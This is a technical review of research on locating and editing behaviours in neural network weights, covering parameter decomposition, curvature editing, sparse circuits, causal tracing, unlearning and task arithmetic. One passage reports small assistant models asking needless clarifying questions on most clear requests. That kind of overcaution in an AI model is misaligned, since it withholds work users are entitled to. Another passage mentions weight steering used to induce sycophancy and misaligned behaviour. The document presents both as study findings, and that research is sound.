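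Weakening the unimportant parts by random amounts is a stricter test than switching them all off together. Suppose one part adds 1 to a value and another subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, so both would count as unimportant under an all-or-nothing test. Weakening them by different amounts does change the value, so SPD must treat both as important. This is the right standard for model editing, because an editor will usually delete one part and keep the other.

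SPD recovered the known mechanisms in all of APD's toy networks and in two harder toy networks that APD could not decompose in practice. Success on toy networks is only weak evidence that language models have mechanisms of this kind.

### A small language model in ten thousand parts

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) appears to contain the largest decomposition of a whole language model published by late 2026. The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the 8-billion-parameter Llama in the head experiments. The decomposition leaves out the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back.

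The new method, VPD, adds a search for the worst masks to SPD's random ones. It adjusts the strengths of the supposedly unimportant components to damage the output as much as possible, then trains the decomposition to withstand that. Bushnaq and colleagues explain why this strictness is needed using a fake decomposition with a separate component for every training text. Each component is built to give the right output on its own text, and all the others are treated as unimportant there. This decomposition reproduces the model perfectly on the training data but amounts to a lookup table. It fails as soon as the other components are allowed to be partly present, because they interfere.

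VPD found about 10,000 parts in use across the model's 24 weight matrices, with an average of 205 needed at each token. Many have a recognisable role. In the attention layers, the parts typically span several heads, which suggests that ablating a head removes pieces of several functions.

The parts can be narrower than anything an editor would call a capability. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing symbol ">" a probability of 55%. Removing one part lowers this to 16%, removing another lowers it to 24%, and removing both lowers it to 5%. Much of the lost probability goes to other closing symbols, such as a round bracket, so the edited model apparently still predicts that something needs closing but is less able to predict which symbol to use.

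It is less clear how far to trust the decomposition. With all its parts at full strength, it predicts text almost as well as the original model (a loss of 2.72 against 2.71). With only the parts marked as having any importance, the loss rises to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. More worryingly, a search for harmful masks found combinations of "unimportant" parts whose partial removal wrecks the model. KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of predictions, is 0.8 after 20 steps of the search and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness may be too much to ask, since a search can exploit faint noise in inactive parts, and that what matters is whether the edits people actually make are safe. That is reasonable, but it means each edit needs its own test for leakage.

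Several parts in the third layer's MLP (numbered layer 2) become active at the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but hardly at all when the same character appears elsewhere. One edit replaced the direction that one of these parts writes with the direction that raises the probability of the letter "o", scaled by a constant. The part still detects emoticons, but the model now completes them as surprised faces.

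They measured leakage on the 20 tokens on either side of an emoticon and on all text where the part is unimportant. They then compared the edit with LoRA adapters trained to do the same thing without changing other predictions. An adapter trained on 947 examples leaked less than the edit on both measures. One trained on 10 examples leaked less near emoticons but more on text in general.

The comparison slightly favours the adapters, because they were trained on examples that the decomposition had picked out. But Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to them, and they describe the example as cherry-picked. The edit also redirects a habit rather than deleting a capability. No other published edit by parameter decomposition seems to have had its leakage measured, so the evidence that these parts are good units for editing comes from one favourable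 case in a very small model.

### Sorting weights by curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) divides the weights by curvature, a method that takes less compute and works on larger models. Curvature describes how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction. If a model has memorised a passage word for word, moving the weights in a direction specific to that passage quickly spoils its recall, so the curvature for that passage is high. Suppose such a direction has a curvature of 20 on one text and 0 on 99 others, for an average of 0.2. A direction that all 100 texts use, with a curvature of 1 on each, averages 1. Sorting by average curvature therefore puts widely shared directions at the top and directions specific to memorised passages near the bottom.

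Computing the curvature for every pair of weights is impossible in a large model, so Merullo and colleagues use an approximation known as K-FAC. For each weight matrix *W* they collect the vectors *a* that enter it and the gradients *g* of the loss at its output, over about 20 million tokens. They average the products *aa*ᵀ and *gg*ᵀ to get two matrices, *A* and *G*, and find the eigenvectors of each, which are the main directions in which the inputs and gradients vary. Every pairing of an output direction *u*ᵢ with an input direction *v*ⱼ gives a rank-one piece of *W*, and

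curvature of the piece ≈ λᵢ · μⱼ

where λᵢ and μⱼ are the matching eigenvalues of *G* and *A*. The edit keeps the pieces with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, 60% in the language model, and deletes the rest.

In the cleanest test, Merullo and colleagues gave random labels to a tenth of an image classifier's training images. A network can learn such labels only by memorising them. Before the edit, the classifier gave the random label for 82% of these images and the correct one for 11%. After the edit, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the correct one for 67%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67% to 72%.

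Using curvature to edit three of the later layers of OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data, reduced recitation of memorised training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. Recitation of famous historical quotations fell from 99.9% to 16.1%, compared with 60% after a method trained on examples of what to forget. Perplexity noticeably worsened, from 19.0 to 22.8. Curvature may explain only part of these reductions, because discarding the directions with the smallest singular values, which needs no data about the loss, did about as well on this model (3.0% on training passages, 17.5% on quotations and a perplexity of 22.5). Curvature had a clearer advantage on quotations in the 1-billion-parameter version and on the images.

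The leakage followed a clear pattern. This table shows the share of its original score that the edited model kept across several tests of each kind.

| Type of task | Share of score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The edit damaged recall of rare facts more than common ones. Accuracy on the largest cities of countries barely changed, while accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78% relative to its original level. In mathematics, the edit seems to have damaged calculation. On one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but answered 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised sums, or that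 it may calculate with precise directions that little else uses.

This method does delete a behaviour, and its side effects were measured on many tasks, but it can't be used to delete a chosen behaviour. It sorts weights by how widely the training data uses them and removes the least widely used first. It would therefore probably remove rare facts about viruses along with rare facts about everything else.

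### Training for small circuits

Another option is to train a model to be easier to divide into components. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the others to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A neuron with only a few connections can't easily take part in many computations.

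They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To test a circuit, they fixed every other neuron and channel at its average value, which avoids some of the problems with setting outputs to zero. At the same task accuracy, circuits in sparse models had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

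The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the mark and copies the second's to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction. The circuit is small enough to follow by hand, and following a circuit this way can also help predict errors. For example, a circuit for nested lists measures depth by averaging over the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. The model does fail on long lists, as do ordinary models of similar ability.

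These circuits come closer to modules than the mathematics heads did, because they are both sufficient and necessary for their tasks. Keeping only the circuit preserves performance on its task, and deleting only the circuit severely damages that performance. Nobody appears to have measured how the deletion affects the model's other abilities, but there is some reason to expect that it does affect them. The main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the task uses nine, and only some of the circuit's neurons and channels keep a single meaning across all the training text.

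At a fixed size, a sparser model predicts text less well. A larger model can make up the loss, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call weight-sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think these models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. Follow-up work has concentrated on understanding the models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

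### Clusters that do not specialise

Training can also discourage connections between groups of neurons without making the whole network sparse. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into clusters and define

clusterability = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

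With *k* equal clusters and weights scattered at random, this is about 1/*k*. An ordinary image classifier, divided into two clusters by an algorithm that looks for the best split, reached only 0.6 where chance gives 0.5. Golechha and colleagues then trained networks with the loss

total loss = ordinary loss − λ · clusterability

so that weights between clusters shrink. They used four clusters and assigned neurons to them arbitrarily, since starting from a better split made no lasting difference.

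Clusterability training did make the circuits smaller. In a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the circuit for a class had on average 61% more parameters without the training than with it. To test specialisation, Golechha and colleagues switched off one cluster at a time and measured accuracy on every class, which is a leakage test for image classes. One cluster was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, and another handled ships but also helped with aeroplanes and birds. However, clusters in the ordinary network specialised just as much. In Gemma, a small language model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialised by type of question with or without the training, and the ordinary version scored better. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a single cluster usually could not make a correct prediction alone. In an earlier version of the paper,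 Golechha and colleagues had interpreted such tests more favourably, as evidence that most inputs needed only one or two clusters.

This result is less surprising because the loss penalises connections between clusters but does not take tasks into account. A network can therefore satisfy it by spreading each task over four clusters that work in parallel and combine their results later. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) encourages modules in image classifiers to specialise by selecting one for each input and switching off the others. Gradient routing goes further by using labels on the training data to decide which weights learn what.

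## Whether locating a behaviour shows where to edit it

Researchers often look for the component that a behaviour depends on because they hope that editing it will be the best way to change the behaviour. Bair and colleagues damage a capability in order to find it, but they don't claim that its location is the best place to edit. They distinguish their approach from unlearning, which has to remove the capability reliably.

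Locating a behaviour could be useful in three ways. It could identify a component the model uses to produce the behaviour, predict where an edit will work, or predict which edits will spare other behaviours and hold up under retraining. A location can be useful in one of these ways without the others. Most of the experiments that test this concern single facts, which are easier to trace than capabilities.

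### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates where a model carries a piece of information while it runs. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of".

The model first runs on the intact prompt, and the researcher saves its internal states, one vector for each token at each layer. In this run "Seattle" has a probability of 92.3%. The researcher then adds random noise to the vectors that represent "The Space Needle" and runs the model again, and the probability falls to 0.1%. In a third run the noise stays, but the researcher overwrites one of the internal states with the saved version and lets the later layers continue from there. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, the restored state carried information that the noise had destroyed. The size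 of the effect is

recovery = (*p* restored − *p* noised) / (*p* intact − *p* noised)

If restoring a state brought the probability back to 47%, the recovery would be about 0.51. Repeating the third run for every token and layer maps where the information is. In practice, researchers restore several adjacent layers at once. Hase and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of five adjacent layers.

Unlike ablation, which finds parts that the model can't do without, tracing finds states that are enough to bring the answer back.

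### The map does not predict the edit

Averaged over many facts, tracing effects are largest in early-to-middle MLP layers. Meng and colleagues therefore chose those layers for ROME, which changes a fact with a rank-one edit to one weight matrix. ROME works well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had located the facts.

Hase and colleagues noticed that individual facts vary a lot around the average. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Many appeared to be outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and a related method make their edits. Some were in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at layer 6 should work best on facts that trace strongly to layer 6.

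To test this, they replaced each fact with a false one, editing one of nine layers in each trial. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, the correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13, so edits tended to work slightly worse on facts that tracing suggested were stored there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success across all trials, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

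ROME hardly ever failed. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little failure for tracing to predict. The 94.7% probably reflects mainly the contrast between the last layer and the others. This still doesn't support the original reasoning, because if an edit works at almost any layer, choosing one doesn't require knowing where the fact is stored. Hase and colleagues also got similar results when they scored edits by whether related facts were left unchanged, so tracing did not predict selectivity either.

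Hase and colleagues also tested four other kinds of edit, including erasing the fact and strengthening it, in case inserting a false fact was the wrong kind to compare with tracing. Across four editing methods, tracing never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation in edit success. It helped most consistently when they trained the model to give the correct answer despite noise in the subject's name, a task that copies the set-up of causal tracing and has little practical use. Erasure matters most for removing capabilities, and tracing was no more useful for it than for inserting false facts.

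Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. They admit this is puzzling, since later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones and swapping layers badly damages a transformer. They did not test the explanation further.

How well average tracing effects predict where editing works may also depend on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with editing in two models that fill in blanked-out words instead of always predicting the next one. In LLaDA, average tracing effects and average editing success had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where the tracing effect had already declined. These correlations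 compare layers, so they don't contradict Hase's finding about individual facts.

### A successful edit is weak evidence of location

Researchers also often support a claim that a behaviour is located in a particular component by editing that component and showing that the behaviour changes as expected. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) tests how strong this evidence is.

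They started from an earlier method for making Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, answer more truthfully. For each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the method trains a probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish true answers from false ones using the head's output. It then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. As the model writes, the method adds to each selected head's output the average difference between that head's outputs on true and false answers.

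Wang and Veitch repeated the procedure with 16 random sets of 16 heads, which did much worse than the selected heads and often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. This gap may not reflect the heads' roles in the model, because the same activations were used both to choose the heads and to calculate the edit. A head with a poor probe would get a poor edit whatever its role.

Wang and Veitch therefore looked for the best possible edit at each set of heads. They trained a rank-one LoRA addition to prefer true answers over false ones, and allowed it to write only through the chosen heads. At the 16 probed heads, this worked about as well as the same training with no restriction on heads. The random sets often worked just as well, so the result at the probed heads does not show that truthfulness is located there. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, and five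 of them matched the unrestricted training. None of the five had an especially accurate probe. If that sample is representative, roughly 200 of the model's heads would work as well, though 24 is too few for a precise estimate.

The single-head result is a little less extreme than it sounds, because the edit writes through one head but its strength at each token depends on the outputs of all the heads in that layer. It can therefore use information that the chosen head doesn't have. The probed heads also kept a small advantage when the model was tested on ranking fixed answers instead of writing new ones. They may be related to how the model represents truth, even if they have no special control over what it writes.

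These results are less surprising given that all heads add to the same residual stream, so a trained edit can send the same signal through almost any head. A successful edit shows that the head can influence the behaviour, but doesn't show that it normally does.

Ablation is less open to this objection because it leaves nothing to optimise. Setting a head to zero is the same operation for every head, so a comparison with random heads is informative. Removing the five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B did far more damage than removing five random ones, which is evidence that the model uses the mathematics heads. It doesn't show what those heads compute, as Nguyen and colleagues point out about their own ablations.

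### A behaviour with a clear location and no clear edit

More recently, *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) tested a behaviour instead of a fact, and included the random control. Small language models acted as office assistants. Each model saw three items and an instruction, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and had to either act or ask a question. Four of the five models asked for clarification on more than 80% of requests that were already clear.

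Zavattari and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that separates asking a question from acting. They moved the model's internal state at the last prompt token along this direction, past the value typical of acting. This turned 72% to 100% of the needless questions into correct actions, depending on the model. Moving it along random directions changed at most one case in 74. The decision therefore has a location in a fairly strong sense, although its depth varied from 55% to 81% of the way through the network.

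In four of the models, the activations also correctly indicated that the request was clear, even when the model went on to ask for clarification. Changing that signal did not affect whether the model asked. So a probe can find information closely related to a behaviour in a place where editing that information does not change the behaviour.

They then tried to make the correction permanent by training two LoRA adapters on the same corrections with the same recipe. One could change only the layers around the decision, and the other had no such limit. In Qwen2.5-3B, the limited adapter met every criterion they had set in advance on all three samples of data, while the ordinary one failed each time to preserve the questions the model should still ask. In Gemma, OLMo-3 and Mistral-Nemo, ordinary fine-tuning did better and the limited adapter failed. In Phi-4, the outcome changed with the random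 seed.

Zavattari and colleagues had written down a rule to predict which models the limited edit would work better on. It failed on the next model they tried, and so did a revised version. The experiment covers one behaviour in a very simple environment, and a rule-based program supplied the corrections. It is still closer to capability editing than the work on facts is, and in this experiment, accurately locating the behaviour did not predict where to train.

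### Lookup and readout

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, accept that causal tracing is a poor guide to editing but argue that other ways of locating a behaviour are better. Earlier research suggests that a model names an athlete's sport in stages. Early MLP layers add the sport to the vector for the athlete's name, a step Guo and colleagues call fact lookup. Later components move this information to the end of the prompt and turn it into an answer.

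Methods that measure effects on the output tend to pick later components, because those act on the answer directly. Damaging them can stop the model from giving the answer (here, a sport) in one format while the sport remains in the residual stream, where another route to the output can still use it. Guo and colleagues instead trained probes to identify the sport at each layer and chose the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B.

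In one experiment, they trained models to forget every basketball player's sport, changing only the weights in the chosen locations. The lookup and tracing locations contained equal numbers of parameters. The table shows accuracy after this training.

| Weights trained | Basketball players, original format | Basketball players, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
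| Causal-tracing locations | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

The edit at the tracing locations mostly disappeared when the question changed to multiple choice, while the edit at the lookup layers survived. The lookup-layer edit beat training the whole model by only about nine points. A model that didn't know the answer would guess among the four sports and score 25%, so both of these models had learned to avoid the answer "basketball". The two right-hand columns hardly differ, so this experiment provides little evidence about selectivity.

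Better evidence comes from a harder task, in which Guo and colleagues changed the sports of 16 or 64 individual athletes, so a model could not succeed by avoiding one word. Only the edits to the lookup layers carried over well to multiple-choice questions, where they scored more than 40 points higher than the other edits. Probes of the early layers also found the original sport almost always in models edited at the tracing locations, but much less often in models edited at the lookup layers.

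Retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes also restored forgotten answers about the other half. It recovered up to 63% of those answers after edits at the tracing locations, and about 20% after edits at the lookup layers. But edits to the whole model, all the MLP layers or even random components resisted relearning almost as well as edits to the lookup layers. The clearest lesson is that editing the readout components is a bad idea. The evidence that targeting the lookup layers is better than editing without localizing first comes mostly from the tests that changed the question format.

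This qualifies Hase's result more than it refutes it, since both groups find that causal tracing chooses poor places to edit. Finding the lookup layers also required a theory of how the model recalls facts, and nobody has such a theory for most capabilities. Arithmetic is a partial exception, but removing the two heads that carry the numbers still leaves the components that add them intact, much as damaging a readout component leaves the fact stored in the model.

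### Testing against a known location

All these studies face the difficulty that nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a piece of information. Comparing localisation methods shows only whether they agree. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *LACUNA* by choosing where the information will be stored before the model learns it.

They continued training two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on a mix of ordinary text and text about 1,200 invented people, including their email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and driving licence numbers. Each person belonged to one of six groups, and each group had its own random 5% of the weights outside the last two layers. Training on text about a person could change only their group's weights, while training on ordinary text could change all the weights. Three groups became the forget set and three the retain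 set, so the forget set's information had gone into a known 15% of the weights outside the last two layers.

A smaller share would have made a more precise target, but neither model memorised enough of the personal details with 1% or 2% of the weights per group. Both did at 5%. The share of the network that could change apparently mattered, rather than the number of weights alone. About 140 million weights (2% of a 7-billion-parameter model) were too few, while about 50 million (5% of a 1-billion-parameter model) were enough. Boglioni and colleagues leave the reason to future work. The failures at 1% and 2% suggest that training by this method can't confine information to an arbitrarily small random set of weights.

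They then applied three existing unlearning methods. AlphaEdit rewrites matrices in a few early-to-middle MLP layers, chosen from earlier research. MemFlex uses gradients to find modules where the information to forget and the information to keep differ. SimNPO trains the model to make the forgotten answers unlikely and can change any weight. For comparison, Boglioni and colleagues also built an "oracle", which is given the correct 15% of weights and trains only those.

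They measure precision by randomly choosing one weight inside the correct set and one outside it, then checking how often the method's changes identify the one inside. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. They tried several ways of scoring the changes and reported each method's best result. These figures are for email addresses in the 7-billion-parameter model, and "recall" is the share of tokens in the correct answer that the model still produced.

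| Method | Precision | Recall, forget set | Recall, retain set | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 37.1% | 69.2% | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.512 | 9.8% | 100% | −28.8 |
| Oracle | 0.911 | 1.6% | 100% | −1.5 |

The existing methods were at best barely better than chance at selecting the correct weights. The oracle's precision is high by design, because it can change only those weights. The comparison somewhat disadvantages AlphaEdit and MemFlex, because they select whole components, while the correct weights were scattered individually through every component. But their precision was no better within the components they edited.

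MemFlex matched the oracle on every test in the table without any precision in targeting the right weights. So editing the right weights isn't necessary to make a model stop giving an answer, which agrees with what Hase and colleagues found for changing an answer. But the match was partly superficial, because after MemFlex the model assigned almost no probability to the retained answers, even though it still produced them. The oracle kept their probability at nearly 100%.

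To test whether the edits lasted, Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on personal details from outside the forget and retain sets, then asked about each forgotten person 200 times. Many email addresses came back after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO, and fewest after the oracle. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO, despite its low precision, resisted the attack as well as the oracle did. The larger model edited with MemFlex also leaked no phone numbers.

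More precise localisation was therefore associated with better removal overall, but the experiment doesn't establish that it was the cause. The oracle used a different training objective from the other methods, and the reported results don't include the control that would settle the matter, which is to apply the oracle's training to an equally large set of wrong weights. The random heads in Wang and Veitch's experiment show why such a control matters. LACUNA also makes selective removal unusually easy because it puts the forget set and the retain set in different weights from the start, which an ordinary model may not do.

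A location can explain a behaviour, provided that the same intervention fails at random locations. The mathematics heads and the direction for asking questions meet that standard, but the truthfulness heads do not. Location does not generally predict where edits work, because edits can succeed in too many other places. Whether it predicts which edits are selective and durable remains an open question. The lookup layers and LACUNA's oracle offer some evidence that it predicts durability, but both concern stored facts, and one of them depends on a location that the researchers created. A developer who has located a capability in an ordinary model still has to compare an edit there with edits elsewhere, and test them all for side effects and relearning.

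## Adding and subtracting behaviours as weight differences

Fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour without anyone having to locate that behaviour first. It also leaves a complete record of the change, since anyone with the weights from before and after can subtract one set from the other. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call this difference a task vector:

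τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(pretrained)

Here θ is the list of all the model's weights, so a model with 7 billion weights has a task vector of 7 billion numbers. Applying the vector to a model gives

θ(new) = θ + λτ

where λ is a scaling coefficient. If θ is the pretrained model, λ = 1 gives the fine-tuned model and λ = 0.5 gives a model halfway between the two. A negative λ moves the weights in the opposite direction, to values that no training run has produced.

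Ilharco and colleagues describe three operations. Adding the vectors for several tasks should give one model that can do them all, and subtracting a vector should make a model worse at its task. The third operation uses analogies. If task A is to B as C is to D, then τ(C) + τ(B) − τ(A) should improve performance on D. None of these operations needs further training once the vectors exist. Ilharco and colleagues choose λ by trying values between 0 and 1, in steps of 0.05 or 0.1, and comparing the results on held-out data.

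*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the success of adding weights in this way to the models' shared starting point. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained checkpoint tend to stay in one region of low loss, so models on the straight line between them also work. Two networks trained separately from scratch have no such relation, and the same neuron may have unrelated functions in each. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) tries to remove the need for a shared starting point by describing each fine-tuning change through measurements on a shared set of inputs instead of through the weights.

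### Subtracting a task

The image experiments used CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by choosing among written labels. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it separately on eight tasks, including handwritten digits, traffic signs and satellite images, and subtracted each task vector from the original model. Their control task was ImageNet, a test with 1,000 mostly everyday categories, and they used the largest λ that kept at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy. The table gives accuracy for the largest of three CLIP models, averaged over the eight tasks.

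| Model | Target task | ImageNet (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the target | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector of the same size | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent on the target | 3.9% | 16.3% |

The rule for choosing λ guaranteed a small loss on ImageNet, so the informative result is how far the target score fell within that limit. The random vector lowered the ImageNet score just as much but the target score by only 3.9 points, so the task vector's direction causes the larger drop in the target score.

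Gradient ascent, which trains the model to raise its loss on the target, severely damaged the model. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) uses logistic regression, a simple classifier, to explain why subtracting a task vector does less damage. In that setting, gradient ascent never converges because the gradient's size never falls below some positive value. A task vector comes from ordinary training, which does converge, so the edit has a limited size, although damage still accumulates over repeated subtractions.

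Individual tasks varied widely around this average. Accuracy on scene recognition fell only from 68.3% to 50.8%, while accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 76.4% to 2.7%. A model that had completely forgotten how to tell the ten digits apart would score about 10%. The much lower score means that the edited model still distinguishes the digits but reliably gives the wrong label.

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on highly toxic online comments, then subtracted the task vector from the original model. They sampled 1,000 texts from each version and used an automatic classifier to count the toxic ones. As a control, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text and allowed it to rise by at most 0.5.

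| GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity (control) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |

Subtracting the toxic vector worked better than training on polite comments on both measures. The effect was smaller in smaller models. In GPT-2 Small, the share of toxic texts fell from 3.7% to 2.5%, a difference that could be due to chance in samples of this size. The large model still produced a good deal of toxic text on a harder set of prompts.

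### Adding tasks and making analogies

To measure addition, Ilharco and colleagues divided each score by that of a model fine-tuned on that task alone, so 100% means matching the single-task model. Adding two of the CLIP vectors gave 98.9% on average, and adding all eight gave 91.2%. Training one model on all eight tasks together gave 99.4%. Addition therefore loses performance as the number of tasks grows, but it needs no joint training. The researchers also tested addition on pairs of language models that other people had fine-tuned from the same T5 checkpoint and posted online. The sums kept 96.7% of the single-task models' performance, even though the tasks were as different as summarising news and classifying film reviews.

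The results for analogies are weaker. In one experiment, Ilharco and colleagues wanted a model to judge whether Yelp reviews were positive, using labelled reviews only from Amazon. They took the vector for judging Amazon reviews and added the difference between a vector trained on unlabelled Yelp text and one trained on unlabelled Amazon text. This raised accuracy on Yelp from 88.6% to 89.9% in the smallest T5 model and from 95.0% to 95.1% in the largest.

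A more striking analogy used pictures of queens, men and women to teach the largest CLIP model to recognise pictures of kings. The model had to label them "something" because it already knew the word "king". Accuracy rose from 0% to 100%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 74.5%. However, the whole collection had only 50 pictures per category. The results also omit the obvious comparison of adding the queen vector alone, which matters because a model that has learned to call queens "something" might well call kings "something" too.

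### Subtracting two opposite models

A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, which is usually more than the intended behaviour. A model trained on toxic comments also learns that its output should be short, informal and about the news. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, address this with contrastive weight steering. They fine-tune the same model twice, once to show a behaviour and once to show its opposite, and take the difference:

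*w* = θ(behaviour) − θ(opposite)

Suppose training on flattering answers moves the model by 1 towards flattery and by 3 towards an answer format. Training on blunt answers to the same questions moves it by 1 away from flattery and by the same 3 towards the format. Subtracting the second change from the first gives a weight difference, *w*, with 2 units of flattery and none of the format. Adding *w* to a model should make it more flattering, and subtracting *w* should make it less so. The more closely the two datasets match in everything except flattery, the more completely the unwanted changes cancel.

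Fierro and Roger used the method to reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, and to induce misaligned behaviour. They found that its effects often generalised further beyond the training examples than those of activation steering before general capabilities suffered. It also partly reversed sycophancy that fine-tuning on another task had caused as a side effect, while keeping the gains on that task.

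These behaviours are habits, and the method suits habits better than capabilities. The opposite of flattery is easy to demonstrate, but the natural opposite of correct arithmetic is wrong arithmetic, and the difference between models trained on each may mostly capture which kind of answer to give. Subtracting that difference could produce a model that can still do the sum but gives a wrong answer, much like the CLIP model with the digits.

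### How much of the difference matters

A task vector changes almost every weight, but most of those changes may be unnecessary. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, test this with grafting, which copies a few fine-tuned weights into the original model and leaves the rest alone. A mask γ has one entry per weight, 1 for a weight to copy and 0 for a weight to leave:

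θ(grafted) = γ ⊙ θ(fine-tuned) + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ(pretrained) = θ(pretrained) + γ ⊙ τ

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so grafting amounts to adding a task vector with most of its entries set to zero.

Panigrahi and colleagues learn the mask by gradient descent. Since a mask of zeros and ones can't change gradually, they let each entry take values between 0 and 1 during training. They start with the few weights that moved most in fine-tuning, then adjust only the mask, leaving the weights fixed, for 100 steps to lower the grafted model's loss on the task. Stopping early keeps the mask close to where it started, and therefore small. Choosing the weights that moved most, without adjusting the mask, works much worse when the mask is this small.

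In RoBERTa-base, a language model with roughly 100 million weights, copying fewer than 8,500 weights (at most 0.01%) recovered over 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. Average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 91.3% on single-sentence tasks, such as judging sentiment, and from 84.3% to 80.9% on tasks that compare two sentences. The grafted models were also much less overconfident than the fully fine-tuned ones, so some of the omitted changes had apparently been harmful.

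Grafting 8,500 weights works because the pretrained model already does nearly everything the task requires, not because those weights contain the ability to judge sentiment. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the uncopied weights to zero instead of their pretrained values, even masks that kept 90% of the fine-tuned weights produced no skill. Ordinary fine-tuning with very few labelled examples reached 90.5% on one sentiment test, against 92.3% with far more. Grafting localises only the last adjustment, which gets a model that already represents sentiment to report it on request. Grafting also doesn't show that the copied weights are necessary, since resetting them in the fine-tuned model might leave the skill in place.

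Whether a small graft exists depends partly on how the model was trained. The main experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, the optimiser that Ilharco and colleagues used, models fine-tuned on one task had no good sparse grafts unless the training also penalised the total movement of the weights. This is probably because AdamW rescales the step for each weight, so weights with small gradients move almost as far as those with large ones. A developer who wants this kind of localisation may therefore have to choose a training method that produces it.

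In a model fine-tuned on eight tasks at once, the masks for different tasks hardly overlapped, and a graft for one task helped only that task and similar ones. Combining the masks for a group of tasks kept about 70% of the gains for that group. AdamW did produce separate masks in this setting, even without the penalty. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that training a model to do well on several tasks encourages this separation.

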